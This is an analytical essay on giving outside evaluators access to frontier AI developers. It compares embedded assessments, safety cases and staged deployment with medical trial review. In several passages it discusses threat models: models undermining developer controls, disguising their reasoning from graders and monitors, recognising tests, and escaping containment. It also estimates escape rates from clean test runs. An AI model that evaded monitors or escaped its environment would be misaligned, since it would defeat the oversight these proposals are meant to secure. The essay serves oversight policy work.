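Until recently, most outside evaluators saw an AI model for a few days shortly before its release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates access into three parts: how much of the model evaluators can use, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. With "black-box" access, evaluators send the model questions and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal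 signals. "White-box" access lets evaluators examine everything inside the model and train it further.

Evaluators with less access are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Companies worry that deeper access could expose trade secrets or ways to defeat their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs and on-site reading rooms.

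Evaluators' time can be just as limited. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, and OpenAI agreed on five business days for evaluating Astra before its public release, but SecureBio got only four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power. A hospital review board, by contrast, can withhold its approval if it needs more time.

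In September 2026 two companies promised outside evaluators much more access. Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on all frontier developers to give them "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would work inside the company, check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and assess its models. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI.

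### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, describes a separate task for each of four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the voluntary White House accord it signed in September.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and approved staff |
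| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Versions saved during the run, records of what the model did, and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems, using Goodfire's own software |

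Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks for its assessment, starting in early December, and hopes to return in 2027 for a longer one with broader access. METR may also assess OpenAI's monitoring, but METR and OpenAI had not agreed on the scope when OpenAI announced the programme.

OpenAI has considerable control over who does the assessments and what they see. It must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. In Apollo's case, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual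 property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, but Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

The assessors look more independent when it comes to payment. Transluce is taking nothing from OpenAI except computing costs, equipment and a place to work. METR says it accepts no funding from AI companies, although it has acknowledged that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the newsletter thezvi describes the arrangement as looking a lot like contract work. The newsletter also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an offer Goodfire reportedly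 turned down.

Apollo and Transluce can both publish, with restrictions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because the finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned by talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers can then see that something is missing, but may not be able to tell how serious it is.

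Transluce controls its own report, but OpenAI can request the removal of non-public information. Their agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that exist only inside OpenAI, including at least one it will test. Since first exposure to a model can come before its release, the ban covers the period when a public warning might be most useful. Transluce will still give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and has an oversight role.

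### Employee-like access

Several AI safety researchers say these agreements fall well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the employees an assessor most needs to hear from.

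Recent dismissals may make staff more cautious. OpenAI fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replies that it is giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. It notes that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally.

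The agreements are an improvement on a four-day test before release. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident had six days on site, according to Mother Jones, whereas Apollo will have months. Some questions also don't require an employee's access, since METR can learn a lot about a training run from its records. But checking whether a company keeps its safety commitments depends on finding out what its staff knew and decided. thezvi notes that none of the four assessors has that job, so OpenAI has not delivered what Altman promised on this point.

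### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They are to watch models develop in training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, speak directly to staff, and test the models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

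This promise is much broader than OpenAI's agreements, but many details were still unsettled when Anthropic made it. The company acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

Payment is a more obvious weakness. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, although it says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Accenture has a separate agreement to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, which makes it resemble a commercial review board that also sells the sponsor's drugs. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies,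 a condition Accenture appears to fail.

Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funding, so Anthropic would not pay it directly. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser, still question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Such ties may be harder to avoid than payments, because many people who can evaluate frontier models have worked with the companies that build them. Anthropic said it would name more evaluators and that Accenture would work with other developers.

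### Prior review or an audit without a veto?

Prior review requires a decision before the experiment starts, and a refusal must stop the experiment. The embedded assessments at OpenAI do not meet this standard. METR is examining a particular training run, and Apollo will look for evidence that training encouraged models to work against their developers. Either could find a fault that leads OpenAI to change its next experiment, but OpenAI does not need permission from either to begin it. Anthropic says that its evaluators' role is to assess, verify and report, and that the company remains responsible for safety.

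Government testing in the United States has had the same limitation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, evaluates models under voluntary agreements with several developers (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). In May 2026 the White House was considering reviewing new models before release, but a bad result would not necessarily have blocked them. Hatheway argues that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That may be too strong for a published audit, because customers, investors and legislators can act on the findings. The argument is much more convincing for an experiment in which a model could escape its test environment in an afternoon, because a report weeks later could not prevent the harm.

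These arrangements most resemble the gene transfer committee after 1997, when its members could discuss a protocol but not stop it. A researcher who ignored the committee still needed the FDA and a local review board to allow the trial.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full report, has the closest thing to a veto at the company. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, committee member Zico Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He reported no resistance from the company. These delays affected releases rather than experiments, and the committee is not an outside reviewer because it belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI.

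OpenAI could turn some of this into prior review without creating a new institution. It could promise not to start a specified kind of training run or dangerous-capability test until the committee had approved a written plan and heard from an assessor who had seen the evidence. The committee and the assessor would both review any later change that affected containment. Outsiders would still have to trust a committee inside OpenAI's structure, but the assessors would be advising a body that could block the experiment before it began.

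## How much evidence should be needed to start

A committee that can block an experiment needs a standard for when to do so. US review boards apply the same two-part test under HHS and FDA rules, according to Teachers College, Columbia University's *ways to minimize human subjects research risk*. First, researchers must minimise the risks to participants. They should use a sound design, avoid exposing anyone to risk unnecessarily and, where appropriate, rely on procedures participants are already having, such as a blood test ordered by their doctor. Second, the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to any expected benefit to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study is expected to produce.

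Neither rule sets a numerical threshold for "reasonable". HHS's *The Belmont Report* (1979), which states the principles behind the US rules, accepts that researchers may have to expose people to risk to learn what is harmful. But it says boards should be explicit about how they judge that risk. In a passage that Vassar College's *What is Risk* reproduces, it says boards should check a study's assumptions, distinguish the nature of a harm from its probability and size, and ask whether the investigators' estimates fit the known facts.

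Boards therefore don't need proof of safety. Michigan State University tells its board not to be overprotective, and accepts that a trial for a life-threatening illness may carry a risk of serious side effects. But the trial's balance of risk and benefit should be at least as good as that of any available treatment. Healthy volunteers usually get no medical benefit from a first-in-human trial, so the board has to weigh their risk only against the knowledge the trial could produce.

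### When nobody knows the probability

Carpenter and Ezell's distinction between Knightian uncertainty and deep ambiguity also applies to medicine. Investigators face uncertainty when they suspect that a new drug may damage the liver but don't know how often. In the 1970s, doctors who treated haemophilia with products made from pooled blood knew about hepatitis but faced deep ambiguity, or ignorance, about HIV, which nobody had yet identified. Risk in the strict sense differs from both because people know the probabilities. For example, hospitals have records of how often anaesthetics kill healthy patients.

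If a board knows the probabilities, it can weigh harms against benefits. If it knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, it can still ask how bad each outcome would be and whether the researchers could contain it. If it doesn't know what the outcomes might be, it can do little more than limit how many people the experiment could affect and make sure that someone watches for surprises.

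Most first-in-human trials begin with considerable uncertainty, so reviewers often start by looking at similar drugs. In 2016, investigators in Rennes, France, tested a drug that blocked an enzyme called FAAH. Other companies had given similar drugs to people without serious harm, but this one killed a healthy volunteer and put five others in hospital. Laboratory researchers later found that it also blocked several other enzymes, which may explain the difference. For a new AI model, the most similar system is usually the developer's previous model, which is poor evidence about anything that only the new one can do.

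Reviewers can also judge risk by tracing the steps that would lead to harm. A drug that activates immune cells deserves extra caution because those cells can activate one another. For an AI experiment, reviewers could trace every route from the model to a computer outside the test. They would need to know only whether a route existed, not how likely the model was to use it. But they could miss one, such as the faulty setting that let a model in training reach the internet in September 2026.

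Another approach is to consider the worst plausible outcome. The outcome has to be plausible, because anyone can imagine a disaster bad enough to forbid any experiment. In a drug trial, the board can ask what would happen to the sickest volunteer and whether the clinic could treat them. According to Mother Jones, METR proposed a method in October 2026 for understanding the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. OpenAI acknowledges that the assessment it later agreed on with METR is narrower.

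Boards also rely on expert judgement, and a US board can invite specialists to advise it without giving them a vote. Their advice is most useful when they explain the analogy or mechanism behind it, because the board can't check a bare estimate such as a 1% chance of disaster.

### Safety cases

AI developers have begun to put this kind of reasoning into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence and an explanation of why that evidence is enough.

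thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims that Apollo Research will assess at OpenAI, and a safety case could use the same structure:

- Training did not reward models for undermining their developer.
- Strong tests do not bring out this behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If monitors could not detect the reasoning, clean test results and a clean internal record would be much weaker evidence, because hidden subversion would look the same as no subversion.

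*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. But Feakins and colleagues find that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on deployment and treats a model as safe because testers found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers justify an aircraft's safety by the decisions they made while designing it, as well as by its test results. A developer that starts its safety case after training has missed the chance to make its own design decisions differently. It may end up with what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely approves what already exists.

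Feakins and colleagues also describe how British safety regulation treats the remaining risk. An operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. They suggest this principle could help with a problem peculiar to catastrophic risks. If a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the harm might count as infinite, and no benefit could outweigh it. The principle only partly solves this problem, because if the harm is infinite, no cost of reducing the risk is disproportionate.

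### OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines

In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, the company proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and The Indian Express describe the technical evidence OpenAI wants, which falls into three areas:

- Alignment training, which means training a model to act as its developer intends. Staff and AI agents should look for faulty tasks that reward cheating. Developers should track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, in case the model learns to disguise it.
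- Containment. Developers should attack their own test environments, using partly trained versions of the model, and check every service the model could touch. They should keep records of its actions in storage that nobody can edit.
- Monitoring. A live system should catch as much misbehaviour as possible and alert a person on call. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

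Once the training team has written the safety case, someone else looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a "dissent report", to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. The leaders responsible for the run are accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

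After a serious incident, researchers should run experiments to find the cause, and the company should publish its conclusions and tell affected outsiders as soon as possible. Developers should also be able to trace everything a misbehaving model was later used for, such as producing training data for another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

This is much stricter than the Preparedness Framework, under which most training runs could begin without a formal decision. The dissent report is a sensible defence against safety that exists only on paper, since its author's job is to find faults. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal deployment or public release. Everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and auditors can only check the case. Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express reports a maximum acceptable risk or a requirement to weigh the risk against the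 expected benefit. That weighing is half of a review board's test.

In November, OpenAI said that a model needed a safety review before moving to the next stage, including internal deployment. It also said developers should train frontier models without live internet access. The company says only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. It says this is because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

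Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, argues that safety cases encourage bad reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Analysing that evidence can also be difficult in practice. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt's team had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents, and he described their work as often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. OpenAI's guidelines also rely partly on AI agents to check training tasks.

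Other critics question whether companies use the safeguards they describe. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say companies have often not deployed safeguards internally. If so, leaving internal deployment out of the guidelines was a serious omission.

Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also included safety cases in their frameworks, but their source for Anthropic is its 2024 policy, which the company has since rewritten. The halting commitments that METR found in companies' policies let work continue until someone finds a problem, whereas OpenAI's guidelines require the developer to justify continuing.

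### What 3,000 clean test runs can show

Suppose a developer tests a model 3,000 times and it never tries to escape. If the model's true rate of escape attempts is *p*, and the runs are independent, the chance of 3,000 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.001, and lower for any higher rate. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model tries to escape at most about once in 1,000 runs. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same limit.

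The tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean about 1,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the developer would need roughly three million clean runs to lower the limit to 1 in a million.

Drug trials have the same problem. If 80 people take a drug in phase 1 and none has a serious reaction, the true rate of such reactions could still be nearly 4%. But the next trial normally involves a few hundred people, while an AI developer can quickly go from thousands of test runs to millions of real ones.

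The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Eighty volunteers differ in their genes, ages and medical histories, so each gives the investigators new information. Copies of a model have identical weights and may do much the same thing when given the same task. Suppose the 3,000 runs consisted of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the task alone determined whether the model failed. The developer would then have only 30 independent results, and the failure rate across similar tasks could be nearly 10%, however many times those 30 tasks were repeated.

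Copies of an AI can also fail together. If 1,000 failures are scattered across a million runs, monitors have many chances to notice the problem and stop the runs, but they may have no such chance if one unusual instruction makes every copy fail at once.

The calculation covers only failures that the testers notice, under conditions like those in the test. If they detect only half the failures, the upper limit doubles to 1 in 500. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much about other settings from such results. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. But Mallen thinks evaluations can be very meaningful, and says there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

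Aircraft manufacturers can't rely on testing alone either. Regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and nobody can fly that many hours in tests. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the measured reliability of the parts, taking into account backup systems that fail independently.

An AI developer could try something similar with its layers of protection. If a model tried to escape once in 1,000 runs, and its test environment failed to hold it once in 1,000 attempts, it would escape about once in a million runs. But this again assumes that the layers fail independently, and a model capable enough to get through one layer may be more likely to get through the next.

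The number of clean runs a reviewer should demand depends on how much harm a single failure could cause. If the model can only damage files on an isolated machine, 3,000 may be plenty. If it could reach a hospital's network, the reviewer should want evidence that containment would hold even if the model tried to escape every time.

### Stating the benefit

A critic could object that nobody can apply the rest of the review board's test to AI, because the benefits are too mixed to weigh. A training run may earn money, produce research findings and lead to products that help the public. OpenAI expects automated AI research to make advanced AI cheaper, support alignment research and improve the defence of critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Cheaper AI could help the public and increase OpenAI's profits,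 but it could also make misuse cheaper.

Drug companies also run trials partly to make money, but review boards don't count the company's profit as a benefit. Reviewers of AI experiments could likewise count only the knowledge gained. That would be less convincing if the developer kept the results secret, so reviewers could count only knowledge that the developer agreed to share.

Developers could also describe the benefits more precisely. The National Academies' *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) treats benefits, like harms, as uncertain outcomes with a probability, size and duration. A developer that expected a model to protect hospitals from hackers could say how likely it was to succeed, how many attacks it would prevent and how long the protection would last. But the developer would want to proceed, so someone else would have to check its estimates.

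Often the reviewer doesn't need to value the benefit. If a smaller model, fewer copies or an isolated machine would produce the same knowledge, the riskier experiment fails the first part of the test, however valuable the knowledge is. This doesn't help when researchers can answer the question only by using the most capable model. Someone must then decide whether the answer is worth the risk.

OpenAI has said that whether to pursue fully autonomous AI self-improvement should depend on "informed democratic choices" about benefits and risks, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. But InfoCom reports that the company does not intend its proposed international standards to be a system for licensing or approving models. Unless governments create such a system, OpenAI's executives will make this choice for its training runs, and the company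 stands to profit from going ahead.

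## Raising exposure in stages

A reviewer with doubts about an experiment can allow it to proceed in stages instead of refusing it. In a first-in-human trial, the board approves a sequence of small exposures, and the investigators need good results from one before they start the next.

Investigators begin by giving a low dose to one volunteer, called a sentinel, sometimes alongside another who receives a placebo. Then they wait, often for at least a day, because a reaction may take time to appear. If the sentinel stays well, the rest of the cohort receives the same dose. A cohort of healthy volunteers often has about eight people. The investigators study the cohort's symptoms and blood tests before giving a new cohort a higher dose. They may double the dose at first, then take smaller steps as they approach a level that could do harm. The protocol sets a maximum dose.

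The low starting dose protects the sentinel, the wait before dosing the others protects the rest of the cohort, and the review between doses protects the next cohort. A 2006 trial in London showed what can happen when the starting dose is too high and there is almost no wait.

### Six men in London

TGN1412 was an antibody that the German company TeGenero hoped would treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and activated the cells without the second signal they normally need. On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men took part in its first human trial at a private research unit in Northwick Park Hospital. Six received the drug and two received a placebo. Staff started a new infusion about every ten minutes.

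Within 90 minutes of their infusions, all six men who had received the drug had a violent inflammatory reaction, with headaches, fever and falling blood pressure. Their organs began to fail within a day and all six went into intensive care. They survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers. The infusions were ten minutes apart, so the staff could not see how the first man reacted before they treated the next. Waiting a few hours after the first infusion would probably have limited the injuries to one person.

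The regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial, and the dose looked cautious by the usual method. Toxicologists find the highest dose that does not harm animals, convert it to a human equivalent, and divide by a safety factor, usually at least ten. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams of TGN1412 per kilogram of body weight. The men received 0.1 milligrams per kilogram, a dose 500 times lower.

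But the monkeys were a poor guide. Researchers later found that this species lacks CD28 on the type of T cell most responsible for the reaction in people, so the drug had much less to act on.

The other method starts from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect. Scientists can estimate that dose from tests on human cells and from how tightly the drug binds its target. In a simple model, the fraction of receptors a drug occupies is *C* / (*C* + *K*), where *C* is the drug's concentration and *K* is the concentration at which half are occupied. The expert group that the British government appointed after the trial estimated that the men's dose would have occupied about 90% of their CD28 receptors, which makes *C* equal to 9*K*. Occupying only 10% would require a concentration of *K*/9, which is 81 times lower. A dose 500 times smaller than one that had not harmed monkeys was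 therefore enough to produce close to the drug's largest possible effect in a person. Researchers in Russia later restarted trials of the antibody at a thousandth of the London dose and raised the dose gradually without causing the same reaction.

In 2007, the European Medicines Agency issued guidance on first-in-human trials. It asked sponsors to identify what made a drug risky, such as an unfamiliar mechanism or a chance that animals respond to it differently from people. For risky drugs, sponsors should consider the lowest dose expected to have an effect when choosing the starting dose. If another method of calculating the starting dose gave a different answer, they should use the lower dose unless they could justify the higher one. They should also leave time between dosing the first volunteers.

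The agency revised the guidance in 2017, after the trial in Rennes that killed a volunteer. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 milligrams without serious harm, but the men who fell ill took 50 milligrams every day, and the first became ill after his fifth dose. The starting dose was not the problem, and the new guidance covered the whole early trial. Sponsors now had to justify each increase, the maximum dose and the move from single to repeated doses, and to say which data they would review before each step.

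### The 3+3 rule

Investigators also need to decide how many good results justify an increase. Trials of cancer drugs, which often enrol patients with few other options, have traditionally used the 3+3 rule, in which three patients receive a dose. If none has a serious toxic reaction, as defined in the protocol, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more patients receive the same dose, and the investigators go higher only if none of those three reacts. If two or more patients react at the same dose, that dose is too high.

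Suppose that a dose would cause a serious reaction in 30% of all patients. The investigators would go higher in either of two cases:

- None of the first three patients reacts. The probability is 0.7³ = 0.343.
- Exactly one of the first three reacts, and none of the next three does. The probability is (3 × 0.3 × 0.7²) × 0.7³ = 0.441 × 0.343 = 0.151.

The total is 0.494, so investigators would raise the dose 49% of the time even though it harms nearly a third of patients.

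The rule works tolerably because toxicity usually rises with the dose, so investigators get another chance to notice it at the next one. If the next dose harms 50% of patients, its chance of passing falls to 17%, and the chance that both doses pass is only about 8%. Each mistake also exposes only a few more people, and the dose they receive is not much higher than the last.

Statisticians have designed more accurate methods. In the continual reassessment method, which dates from 1990, investigators assume a curve that relates dose to toxicity and redraw it as results arrive. They can then use evidence from every dose tested so far to choose the next one. But they must know roughly what shape the curve should have and be able to say what the dose is.

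### What is a dose of AI?

**Computing power** is the easiest candidate to measure before an experiment starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) explains that governments would prefer to regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often discover those abilities only after training a model or even releasing it. Before a run begins, a regulator can ask how much computation it will use, and can check the answer because the largest runs need enormous data centres. Belfield proposes that developers first notify governments of such runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually obtain approval.

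However, the steps on this scale are large. Belfield reports that GPT-4 used about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, and expected each leading company to do only one or two frontier runs a year. Developers also keep finding ways to get more from the same computation, so a fixed amount produces more capable models over time. Anthropic recognised this in June 2026 when it proposed a law for large companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company wanted to eventually replace that threshold with one based on capability.

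**Measured capability** is closer to what reviewers care about, and OpenAI already uses it to define its High and Critical thresholds. But a developer can measure it only once training has begun, and only for abilities that someone has thought to test.

**Tools and permissions** determine what a model can affect. A model that can edit a company's code or move money has a higher dose of access than one that only answers questions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a similar idea that the FDA's device centre explored for medical AI in August 2026. The centre suggested judging a device by how independently it acts, from giving information to acting alone, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Including both in the dose is sensible, since a fully independent system that schedules appointments may be safer than a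 closely supervised one that adjusts a ventilator.

The number of copies of an AI matters because copies can work faster than people can supervise them, and may be able to cooperate. The number of users is the most familiar scale, since drug trials also grow from dozens of people to thousands. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and watched for misuse between releases. But it could not take back a version that people had already downloaded.

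Of these candidates, only adding tools, copies or users resembles raising the dose of a drug, because it increases exposure to the same model. Increasing computing power or capability produces a different model. Investigators would learn little about either change from a trial that raised the dose from 10 to 20 milligrams and changed the molecule at the same time.

### OpenAI's three stages

The closest example of raising a single model's exposure in stages is in OpenAI's account of November 18, 2026, which describes a safety review before the model moves from research to internal deployment and another before external deployment. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on a sealed network because it can't yet be confident how the model will behave. To test the barriers, teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, break through security boundaries and contact other agents they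 should be isolated from.

Internal deployment relaxes most of these restrictions, since employees can give the model access to the company's own systems and much more of the internet. According to IT之家, OpenAI then relies more on the model's own behaviour and on monitoring. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

That is the right question, since a model that is safe in a sealed environment may not be safe with an employee's permissions. But three stages are very few by medical standards. Moving from a sealed network to the company's own infrastructure is like going from the starting dose almost to the maximum, unless OpenAI adds smaller steps within the stage.

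A developer could add several stages. The model could first suggest actions that nobody carries out, then read a copy of some code, then change the copy, and then change the real code with a person approving each edit. One team could use it for a week before a hundred teams did. The developer would decide beforehand what result at each stage would allow the next. The developer could also hold back a second copy of the model until the first had finished its work, as trial investigators hold back other volunteers after dosing the first, called the sentinel.

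OpenAI did something like this after the Hugging Face incident. It stopped its frontier models from running code or using tools that could reach the internet in its research clusters, then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed workloads one at a time before letting them resume, according to Help Net Security. This exposed the outside world to the models in small, reversible steps. OpenAI also used smaller training runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about models' behaviour before its largest planned run. Those runs were useful, but the largest run could still produce a model with abilities none of the smaller ones had.

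### Limits on capability

Two proposals published on November 30, 2026 would apply staged escalation across companies. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, calls for limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. OpenAI would measure the thresholds partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what models do.

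Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The model assigns a probability *p* to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* for the tokens that actually come next, so a lower score means better predictions. The OpenAI essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives scores for several models on the company's own code. The middle column below converts each score into the typical probability that the model gave the correct token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

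| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What the models could do |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Reason productively in written steps |
| Below 0.80 | Above 45% | Transform work in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Unknown |

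A developer can calculate the score during the first phase of training, when the model only predicts text. The score suits review because a developer could stop at an agreed limit before giving the model any tools. Pachocki wants the industry to agree on such a limit and on a concrete achievement that would allow developers to go beyond it. His example of such an achievement is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

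But the table also shows how little the number predicts. Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores, and he doesn't know what will appear next. He acknowledges four problems with the measure:

- Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- A score does not correspond to any particular task.
- Perplexity does not register improvements from later training, including written reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do.
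- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, and as models approach it, smaller improvements will bring larger jumps in ability.

For a safety limit, perplexity's most damaging flaw is that it misses the effect of later training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later training. Under a threshold based on perplexity alone, the two models would have counted as nearly the same dose.

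Outsiders would also struggle to check the scores. Infocom, citing TechCrunch, notes that they come from OpenAI's internal code, which others cannot use to verify them. Microsoft's head of AI objects that different companies' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI recommends combining perplexity with other evaluations, which answers some of these objections. thezvi still considers the score highly useful, and it is probably a better guide than computation alone because it reflects efficiency gains in the first phase of training.

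The larger gap is in enforcement. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that did not. The limit would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Investigators can also change a drug trial's maximum dose, but they have to ask the review board.

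Anthropic's chief executive would put much of this into law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the danger from AI is not a fixed probability, because it depends on how developers build and test their systems. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out the five principles he proposes for legislation, which would apply only to frontier companies:

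1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as at release, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
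5. Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and would have a qualified agency set them. His proposal is much closer to medical approval than OpenAI's is, because someone outside the company could refuse the next step. It would also cover training and internal use, where first exposure can occur.

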